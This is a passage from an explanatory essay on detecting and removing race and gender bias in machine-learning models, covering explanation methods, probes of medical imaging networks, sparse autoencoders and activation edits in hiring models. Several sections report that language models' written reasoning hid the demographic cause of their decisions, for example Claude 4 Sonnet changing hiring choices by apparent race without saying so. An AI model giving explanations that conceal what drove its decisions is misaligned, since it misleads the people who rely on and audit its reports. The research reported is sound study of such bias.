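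Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, census and German credit data. It removed the protected attribute's influence and left the influence of the two features most correlated with it roughly unchanged. Most of the rival methods produced smaller gaps in outcomes between groups, but they were less accurate and either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of the correlated features. In one simulation, methods that required equal results made the model rely on a feature irrelevant to the outcome, because it could offset group differences in a relevant one.

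The method also has limits. If employers have underpaid group B, the bank would have to correct the salaries before using them. The experiments used only simple logistic models.

### Finding a signal nobody suspects

In the bank examples, region is an obvious thing to check. But Doshi-Velez and Kim argued for inspection partly because it might reveal a bias nobody had thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could do this for neural networks that classify images.

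The researchers planted the faults themselves, so they knew the right answer. In one experiment, networks estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and the team pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other experiments, the false signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the category paired with that signal in training more than 85% of the time.

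Attribution maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. The team compared these maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. When hand X-ray networks that relied on the tag were given images containing it, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so the maps could support an existing suspicion about the tag. But maps from a sound network that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. All the methods did poorly at revealing the blur.

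The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median answers for faulty networks:

| Explanation shown | People not warned about false signals | People warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
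| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes. All three kinds of explanation made people more doubtful, but a score of 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw the influential training images also gave sound networks a 3. Only those who had both a warning and a concept test tended to reject the faulty network.

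These results concern image classifiers and explanation methods from several years ago. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar research on text in which success depended on the task and the type of signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown and suggested, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective.

### Do explanations help people judge fairness?

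Even an accurate explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found that researchers mostly measure how fair people think a system is, and only a few measure bias in the decisions people make with its help.

Dodge and colleagues studied opinions by showing 160 online workers predictions about reoffending, with explanations in one of four styles. Half saw predictions from a model trained on the raw data, and the rest saw predictions from a corrected version in which race had almost no weight. Participants rated the raw model as less fair. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that a change of race would have reversed. Counterfactual explanations made this difference clearest, but only for people who already thought using race was unfair. A third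 of the participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view. Whether participants objected to the same fact about the model depended on their own values.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Participants saw AI recommendations, eight of which were correct. One group also saw highlighted words from a model that relied on gendered terms such as "husband," and another saw highlights from a model that relied on job-related terms such as "faculty." A third group saw no highlights. All three groups received the same recommendations.

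People whose explanations showed gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those whose explanations showed job-related words, although both models made the same recommendations. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate. Participants without explanations got 59% of the biographies right, compared with 57% for those who saw job-related words and 58% for those who saw gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance.

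Explanations did change whom participants misclassified. Without them, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19 points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. However, the people who saw gendered words highlighted were no better at spotting errors. They became more likely to overrule the AI when it classed a woman as a teacher, whether or not she was one. According to Gallaga's university summary of the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than people who saw job-related words.

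Neither experiment tested whether people would recognise a less obvious proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people judged loan applications with help from a biased AI that approved 60% of men and 40% of women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

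Explanations of how much each feature contributed helped people notice the bias when the feature was gender, but not when it was university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the AI's predictions. Their decisions were also more accurate, because Goyal and colleagues had built the data so that women repaid late more often. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the AI's predictions instead of questioning them.

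After this first round, the team told participants that the AI had failed a common test for equal approval rates. They also told some of those who had seen universities which colleges were associated with women. With explanations, this information made people in the university group more likely to recognise the unfairness and to approve women. Without explanations, learning about both the bias and the colleges changed people's opinion of the AI but did not make their decisions significantly more equal, so the explanations were useful once people knew what the proxy stood for.

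### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims about explanations and fairness into seven types. The broadest was that explanations make AI fairer in some unspecified sense. Others were that explanations help people measure bias, find its sources or reduce it. Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague, or poorly matched to what the methods can do. Some articles counted any reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without giving a reason. Others aimed to make people see a system as fair, which is questionable when the system may not be. Companies can also make a biased model's explanations look neutral.

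Defenders of attributions can accept most of this and still use them to form hypotheses. Deck and colleagues quote researchers who claim only that explanations help identify variables that may be driving unfair outcomes. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) also accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but it considers that they cannot address many aspects of fairness, such as how a problem is framed and where the data come from. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to examine attributions for images that contain it.

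This defence is persuasive for models with named inputs. At the bank that approves northerners and well-paid southerners, the scores point to region as the source of the gap. An auditor can then find out why the bank uses region and test how approvals change when the model no longer has it. The defence is weaker for images, because an attribution map scores pixels, and no pixel is labelled as race or sex. If the signs of a patient's sex are spread across an X-ray, as the blur was across the background, a map may highlight much of the image without showing what the network has found there.

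## How can one tell that a neural network has learned race or sex?

Probing tests whether a small classifier can predict a named attribute, such as sex, from the network's activations, whereas an attribution map does not start from a named attribute.

### How a probe works

A neural network processes an X-ray in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. In DenseNet-121, a common network in medical research, the second-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers, called activations, for each image. The final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to score a disease.

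To probe for race, a researcher freezes the network so that its weights cannot change, runs many X-rays through it, and stores the activations alongside each patient's recorded race. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which fits weights of its own:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄ + b

Each h is an activation, each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The researcher then checks the probe's predictions on patients who were not in its training data. The usual measure is again AUROC, the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of patients from different groups. Random guessing gives 0.5.

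A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. The network's final layer may weigh the activations differently than the probe does.

### Race in medical images

The first striking results came from radiology. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. They used three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each and several smaller sets of other images. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

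The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. They tested how well other facts about the patients predicted race without the image:

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and they still scored about 0.95 after Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. The score dropped to 0.75 in one check, where the team trained a network on data with an equal distribution of disease. The team accepts that several features together could explain part of the result, but could not identify which.

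The researchers also could not find the signal in any one place. In most cases, a network could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. A filter that left only fine texture made the pictures unrecognisable as X-rays, even to the radiologists on the team, yet networks trained on the filtered pictures could still predict race. This suggests that it would be difficult to make a model "colourblind" by editing race out of its images.

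However, these networks were trained to predict race. Their success shows that medical images contain information about race, but a network trained to detect disease might not learn it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested this with a probe. The team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its final layer with one that predicted race. The probe scored 0.86 for Black patients.

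The published paper goes further and concludes that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. It acknowledges that it did not measure any new disparities. Instead, it combines its own finding with earlier reports that diagnostic models perform unequally. But a model can encode race and perform unequally without one causing the other.

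### Did the disease model learn race?

Glocker and colleagues repeated the race probe on four networks, using the same collection of X-rays, and the comparison makes the 0.86 look less alarming. One network had been trained to detect disease in all patients, and another in white patients only. A third had been trained to classify everyday photographs, without any medical images. The last was untrained, with random weights.

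| Source of the activations | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Photograph model | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph model cannot have learned to recognise race in X-rays, but the probe did as well on its activations as on the disease model's. The probe also recovered much of the signal from the untrained network. Learning to detect disease therefore added almost nothing to what a probe could recover about race. When the team trained a network on disease, sex and race together, its average score for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's on the disease model, so the X-rays contained much more information about race than the disease model had learned.

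Later work is consistent with this. Kim and colleagues probed six networks, four of them trained only on general images, and could tell Black from white patients with an average AUROC of 0.83. Anyone who reports that a diagnostic model "has learned race" based on a probe should therefore also report how well the same probe performs on a network that had no opportunity to learn it.

### Did the probe do the learning?

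A high score can also come from the probe itself, which is a trained model too. A control task checks for this by training the same kind of probe to predict meaningless labels.

For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each patient and label all of that patient's X-rays "heads" or "tails." The probe trains on some of the X-rays and then predicts the labels of the others. The coin toss is unrelated to anything in the X-rays, so the probe can do better than chance only by memorising which patient got which label. If it is right 90% of the time about race and 55% of the time about the coin, the activations probably made race easy to read. If the figures are 92% and 88%, most of the probe's success on race may come from recognising patients. Researchers call the difference between the two figures the probe's selectivity.

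Glocker and colleagues used a dataset with about three X-rays per patient, so their model could have done well on the test by memorising patients. They prevented this by never putting the same patient's images in both the training and test sets.

Even a probe that memorises nothing can mislead if it does too much computation of its own. If a researcher used one of Gichoya and colleagues' large networks as a probe on raw pixels, it would predict race very well, but the result would describe the X-rays and not the model under study. Most probes are linear for this reason, but a linear probe misses anything the activations encode in a more complicated way. Kim and colleagues subtracted everything a linear formula could detect about race from their networks' activations, and a small neural network still recovered race with an AUROC of 0.91, higher than the linear probes had scored before the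 subtraction. The activations clearly still contained information about race, but it is hard to say how much processing the small network did to extract it.

Other detection methods need controls as well. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit from 2026, combines 13 methods for finding signs that a medical model relies on a shortcut such as race or sex. On data built to contain no shortcut, three of the 13 raised a false alarm every time.

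### What followed in medical imaging

Glocker and colleagues also asked whether disease models rely on the race information they contain. They examined the directions in which a network's activations vary most from patient to patient. In the network trained on disease, sex and race together, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. These directions are at right angles, so the network could score disease without using race. In the model trained only on disease, they saw no clear pattern for race or sex.

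Glocker and colleagues' comparison of results between groups was less reassuring. Some differences disappeared when they balanced the test data for race, age and how common each disease was. But in one dataset the model still found fluid around the lungs in only 72% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of the white patients. They also found a statistical link between race and the model's scores for this condition. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their visual method could miss weak links.

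Later studies found that medical imaging models often encode demographic attributes. In 2024, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported that frozen models trained to detect disease in chest, eye or skin images contained information about age, race and sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a probe of a vision-language model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and found that the model encoded more demographic information than the radiologists could see.

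How strongly a network encodes an attribute turned out to be a poor guide to how unfair it is. A 2023 paper, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed measuring whether fairness changes with the strength of encoding. In Kim and colleagues' data, accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and subtracting the linear signal for race from the activations left this gap almost unchanged. They suggest that the gap comes mainly from differences between groups in how often each finding occurs and what it looks like.

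Researchers still disagree about which features of an image the networks use. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds at more than one hospital. Their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well between hospitals, which suggests that the networks were using other differences between the groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that how the patient is positioned during the X-ray contributes heavily to race prediction. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how two sets of images differ, also attributes race prediction largely to causes outside biology, such as how staff take the images.

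Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this explanation because their networks still predicted race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. But staff can position patients differently on the same machine, so the two findings are compatible. The cause matters because if it lies in how X-rays are taken, rather than in patients' bodies, a hospital can standardise the procedure.

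### From neurons to latents

A probe can detect only what a researcher trains it to detect. Researchers can instead examine a network's individual units, called neurons, and work out what each responds to. This is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations.

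For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the first concept produces the activations (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87). If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the concept could be the second or the third. Someone who knows the three combinations can tell which it is by looking at both neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to discover such combinations automatically. It is a second network that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

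(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of all the latents)

The second term penalizes every active latent, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. Researchers hope that each latent then stands for one concept, as each of the three combinations does in the example. Training needs no labels, so the latents might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

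### A latent that tracks race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied this method to the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of small open language models from Google. They used existing autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, and discharge summaries of Black and white adults at a Boston hospital. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned the patient's race.

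For each summary, they recorded each latent's highest value on any word, then trained a probe to predict race from these values. In both models, the latent with the most weight was one for references to African Americans. That latent alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

An AUROC of 0.63 is far below what probes achieve on X-rays, but a latent has the advantage that one can look up the passages that activate it. This one activated on "Black" and "African-American," as expected, and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also activated on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

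To test whether the latent affects what the model writes, the researchers steered the model by artificially raising the latent's value. They gave it 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked it to name each patient's race, judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. Steering raised the share of patients judged to be at risk by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Steering with a latent for white people lowered the share by 1 percentage point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

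These figures show that the latent can cause the judgment, but they don't measure how much a patient's race matters in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how often it produced a "yes." The latent also responds to gunshots and arrests, so raising it may have suggested violence directly, although they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect, because the latents for white people came from later layers of the models.

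The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. After steering, the smaller model identified every patient as Black, as Ahsan and Wallace intended. But when they searched the explanations for words such as "African," "Black" and "racial," they found none. In one case, the model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. A doctor reading that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race was involved.

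### Removing the latent

The researchers next asked the models to invent short case histories of patients with a given condition. They compared the unchanged model, the model instructed to avoid stereotypes, and the model with the race latent set to zero.

| Share of invented patients who were Black | Unchanged | Instruction | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
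| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction every time. Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as an improvement. This is reasonable for shares this high, but fibroids are more common among Black women, so the right share is not obvious.

The researchers then gave the models more realistic tasks, which were to judge from a real summary whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or to decide from a medical case whether to offer pain relief. Each case came in two versions that differed in the patient's race. Race affected the answers in all five tests. In the largest effect, the odds that the larger model would consider a patient at risk of fibroids were about 1.7 times as high when the summary described her as African American. The smaller model was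 more willing to offer pain relief to Black patients, so the bias did not always disadvantage them.

This time the researchers removed every latent they had identified as related to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This made no difference to the bias in three of the five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Removing latents from five layers at once worked no better. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four tests, though it overcorrected in the test on cocaine.

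Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be mixed up with medical concepts in complex tasks. If so, a latent that seems to represent a clinical condition could be "race information in disguise," and removing it could make the diagnosis worse. But the two Gemma models may not be typical, because other researchers report more success at removing race and gender from models that screen job applicants.

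### Direct and indirect cues

Since most medical notes do not state the patient's race, much depends on what a model infers from other details. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied this in three open models from different countries: Llama 3.1 from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen 2.5 from China. They used sentences from clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or hinted at it, for instance by mentioning that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter. They trained separate probes for the two kinds of sentence, with three possible answers (white, Black or Asian):

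| Probe accuracy | Race stated | Race hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen | 90% | 82% |
| Mistral | 91% | 76% |

Accuracy can make a probe look better than it is when one group is much larger than the others. On macro-F1, which counts every group equally, Mistral scored slightly lower when the notes stated race (0.70) than when they only implied it (0.74).

Hu and colleagues translated the probes' weights into the words each model associates with them to see what the probes had found. When notes stated race, the words were mostly names of groups, such as "Asian" and "African." When notes contained only indirect clues to race, the words were mostly places, such as Russia for white patients and Haiti for Black patients. Russia appeared because Russian was the most common language mentioned for white patients in these notes, so the same method might produce different associations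 at another hospital. The researchers also found individual neurons linked to slavery, segregation and offensive racial terms.

They then asked the models to name the patient's race from the hints. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, even though a probe could predict race from its activations with 80% accuracy. Llama's activations evidently contained information that its answers did not reflect, so a probe's accuracy can overstate how much a model will use an attribute.

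Hu and colleagues used neurons they had found in notes that stated race. When they forced the neurons for the wrongly predicted group to push in the opposite direction, each model's most common error disappeared. The mildest setting corrected all of Qwen's misclassified cases, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's, though Qwen had only 27 such cases and Mistral only 16. At the strongest setting, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

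Changing the neurons linked to places and languages had less effect, even in Llama, where they were highly active. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate, because many of them carry such hints. The task was also simply to name a race, so suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" should make that answer less likely. The researchers did not test whether the same neurons influence a diagnosis or a treatment.

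### Misleading labels

People can't interpret thousands of latents by hand, so another language model usually labels each one from examples of text that activates it, and the labels depend on those examples. Ahsan and Wallace found that a latent with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in medical notes. Another, labeled as being about building highways, responded to words such as "bypass" and was actually about blood vessels. Both labels made sense for general text, where replaced parts usually belong to cars, but the researchers had to generate new labels from clinical notes.

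New labels can mislead too. One latent was labeled "the patient being of Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian," but the researchers found that it responded to any ethnicity. The latents for "white" in the middle layers also responded to "white blood cell."

A probe can identify a group even when the words associated with its weights make no sense as a label. Hu and colleagues trained another set of probes on statements about minority groups, and the one for Qwen identified the group correctly about 75% of the time. But the words associated with its weights for Black people were fragments of computer code and unrelated terms. Someone who judged the probe by those words would conclude that it didn't detect anything.

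Labels also affect which proxies an auditor notices. The five latents that best predicted race in the larger Gemma model included one for family relationships and one for descriptions of a patient as "interactive." In the smaller model, one of the five concerned dementia and other conditions of old age. An auditor who searched the labels for race would miss all of these. In their realistic tests, Ahsan and Wallace selected latents for removal by looking for labels about race and ethnicity, so they did not remove these possible proxies.

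### What a search for known attributes leaves out

A probe needs data from enough people whose group membership is recorded. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently. Hu and colleagues' clinical data included three Native American patients and no Native Hawaiians. A model could encode membership of these groups as clearly as it encodes being Black or white, and these studies would not have detected it. The same is true of religion, disability or sexual orientation wherever hospitals do not record them.

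Linear probes can also miss a recorded attribute. If two activations revealed sex only in combination, as the coin and Y revealed race in the earlier example, no weighted sum of them could separate men from women. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their search for neurons could miss such combinations.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without records of group membership, but someone still has to recognise what its latents mean. Ahsan and Wallace found the associations with cocaine and prison by reading the passages that activated one latent. They used records of each patient's race to pick that latent out of 16,000.

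## How can one tell whether a network uses what it has learned, and can that be removed?

Finding race in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. To find out, a researcher changes a signal inside the network, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes. Ablation removes the signal, steering strengthens it, and patching replaces it with the value it had on a different input. The search for proxies in decision trees worked in a similar way, by replacing the result of one step with the result for another applicant, but in a neural network it is much harder to know which numbers make up the signal.

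### Early attempts with word embeddings

Researchers first encountered this problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings trained on Google News in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", and also roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

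The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" defines a gender direction, and a word's projection on it measures how far the word lies towards one end. Bolukbasi and colleagues set this projection to zero for words such as "nurse", whose definitions don't specify a gender, and left words such as "queen" unchanged.

The edit removed the bias by that measure, but a classifier could still detect it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words that had been most biased, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict which gender each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned towards. It was right 98% of the time with the original embedding and 89% with the edited one. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the edit had barely changed the distances between such words. A program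 for screening CVs could therefore learn to prefer one gender's cluster of words to the other's without using the he–she direction.

### Tracing gender through GPT-2

A language model recomputes its numbers for each word at every layer, so there are many more places to look. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medicine to search GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. To separate the drug's direct effect from the aspirin's, one would like to see the same patient take the drug but no extra aspirin. Researchers can't repeat a patient's treatment with only that change, but they can rerun a language model with a comparable one.

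After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, about 94 times as high. They then tested individual neurons by keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving one neuron the activation it would have had for "man". If this moved the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, changing that neuron alone would have raised it by half. They also ran the reverse test, changing the word to "man" while keeping the neuron's activation at its value for "nurse".

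Larger versions of GPT-2 showed larger effects, and a fairly small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. Unlike a probe's score, this is evidence that the model uses those neurons when it picks a pronoun, but picking a pronoun is very different from making a decision about a person.

### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions by giving language models real CVs from IT workers and asking whether to interview each candidate. The versions of each CV differed only in name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

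The instructions worked with bare prompts, where four open models had race gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points. The gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and were generally smaller for gender.

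It was hard to predict when a gap would appear. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed it, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages on Meta's page that praise variety in people's backgrounds, which had seemed an obvious cause, and the gaps stayed about as large.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing.

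The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams" for her long experience and leadership but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

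### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the four open models. They began with a separate set of invented scenarios in which only the person's race or gender varied. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the difference by how much that activation normally varies, so that a few very large activations would not dominate, and then rescaled the list to length 1 to get a direction, *u*.

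Next they projected both group averages onto *u* and took the midpoint, *b*. When the model reads a CV, the edit changes each list of activations, *v*, to

v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

where v·u is the projection of *v* onto *u*.

Suppose the two groups' averages project to 2.0 and −1.0, so that *b* is 0.5. For a candidate whose activations project to 1.8, b − v·u is −1.3, so the edit subtracts 1.3 units of *u* and the projection becomes 0.5. A candidate at −0.7 gains 1.2 units and also ends up at 0.5. The model can no longer distinguish the two candidates along this direction, and the parts of their activations at right angles to it are unchanged.

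Plain ablation would set every projection to zero instead. In this example, zero is one unit from the second group's average and two from the first's, so every candidate would look more like the second group. Zero could also be an unusual value for the model. In early trials, plain ablation damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore used the midpoint, and applied the edit for both race and gender at every layer and every word.

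The gaps shrank to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all. The edit also removed most of the advantage for graduates of Howard and Morehouse. This is good evidence that the models were using race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, but they had built the edit from different texts, which varied race and did not involve colleges.

### What the edit cost

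A model that rejected everyone would have no gap either, so the edit's other effects matter. This table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of candidates accepted when prompts included realistic details:

| | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
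| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Three of the models lost little general ability. With bare prompts, where there was no bias to fix, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the bigger changes in the table mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If the model had a 12-point gap for race and another for gender, and the edit closed both by raising the less favoured groups, the average would rise by 12 points. It actually rose by 13.5, which means an employer would interview a quarter more people. The edit seems to have made the model less selective as well as less biased.

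The study covers only Black and white candidates and men and women, and most of its prompts lack detailed job descriptions. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model could not use it.

Other characteristics need their own tests. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that 29 language models favoured women and Black candidates, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests, but penalised disabled candidates. It also found that alignment, the later training meant to make a model behave well, shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired and those of race and gender towards higher odds. Neutralising race and gender would probably not fix the penalty for disability, and might worsen it, since *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing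 one bias can aggravate others left untreated.

### Could inspection have predicted the gaps?

The edit came after behavioural tests had already exposed the problem. Inspection would be more valuable if it could reveal bias in a model that still looked fair. Karvonen and Marks tried this in an appendix. They ran the models on simple prompts and used sparse autoencoders to estimate which latents influenced whether the models answered "yes" or "no". Models with more race and gender latents among these tended to show larger gaps later in realistic tests.

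The researchers consider this weak evidence. They had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they could have found a pattern by chance. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified an internal direction for expertise and showed that steering models along it changed how often they hired candidates. Signals that affect hiring differed between demographic groups even where the hiring decisions did not directly show a difference. The paper concludes that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions a model encodes. That may be true, but a distinction that never affects a decision has not yet harmed anyone. Whether it would affect decisions under a more realistic prompt has to be tested.

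### Changing the output without erasing the attribute

Concept erasure aims to change a model's activations until nobody can recover an attribute such as race or gender from them. Karvonen and Marks did not attempt anything this ambitious, but they cite an earlier method, LEACE, that makes the average activations of two groups identical. The best-fitting linear probe then makes the same prediction whatever the activations are. But groups with the same average can still differ in ways that a more flexible probe can detect, as happened with race in chest X-rays.

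An edit can even leave the attribute easier to read. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared ways of switching gender in the activations of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so that the model would favour words for the other gender. Freshly trained probes then tried to recover the original gender and the person's profession:

| | Switched to the new gender | Original gender recovered | Profession recovered |
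|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Matching the group averages | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a gender direction | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| The paper's own method | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The middle two methods usually changed the output, yet they made the original gender more obvious, probably because they push men's and women's activations in opposite directions, which leaves a trace. The paper's own method hid much more of the original gender but lost some information about profession. An auditor who saw only the switched outputs could not tell which of these had happened. If another program takes the activations as input, as insurers' pricing models may do with embeddings, the remaining signal could still affect its results.

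### Does a bias sit in one place?

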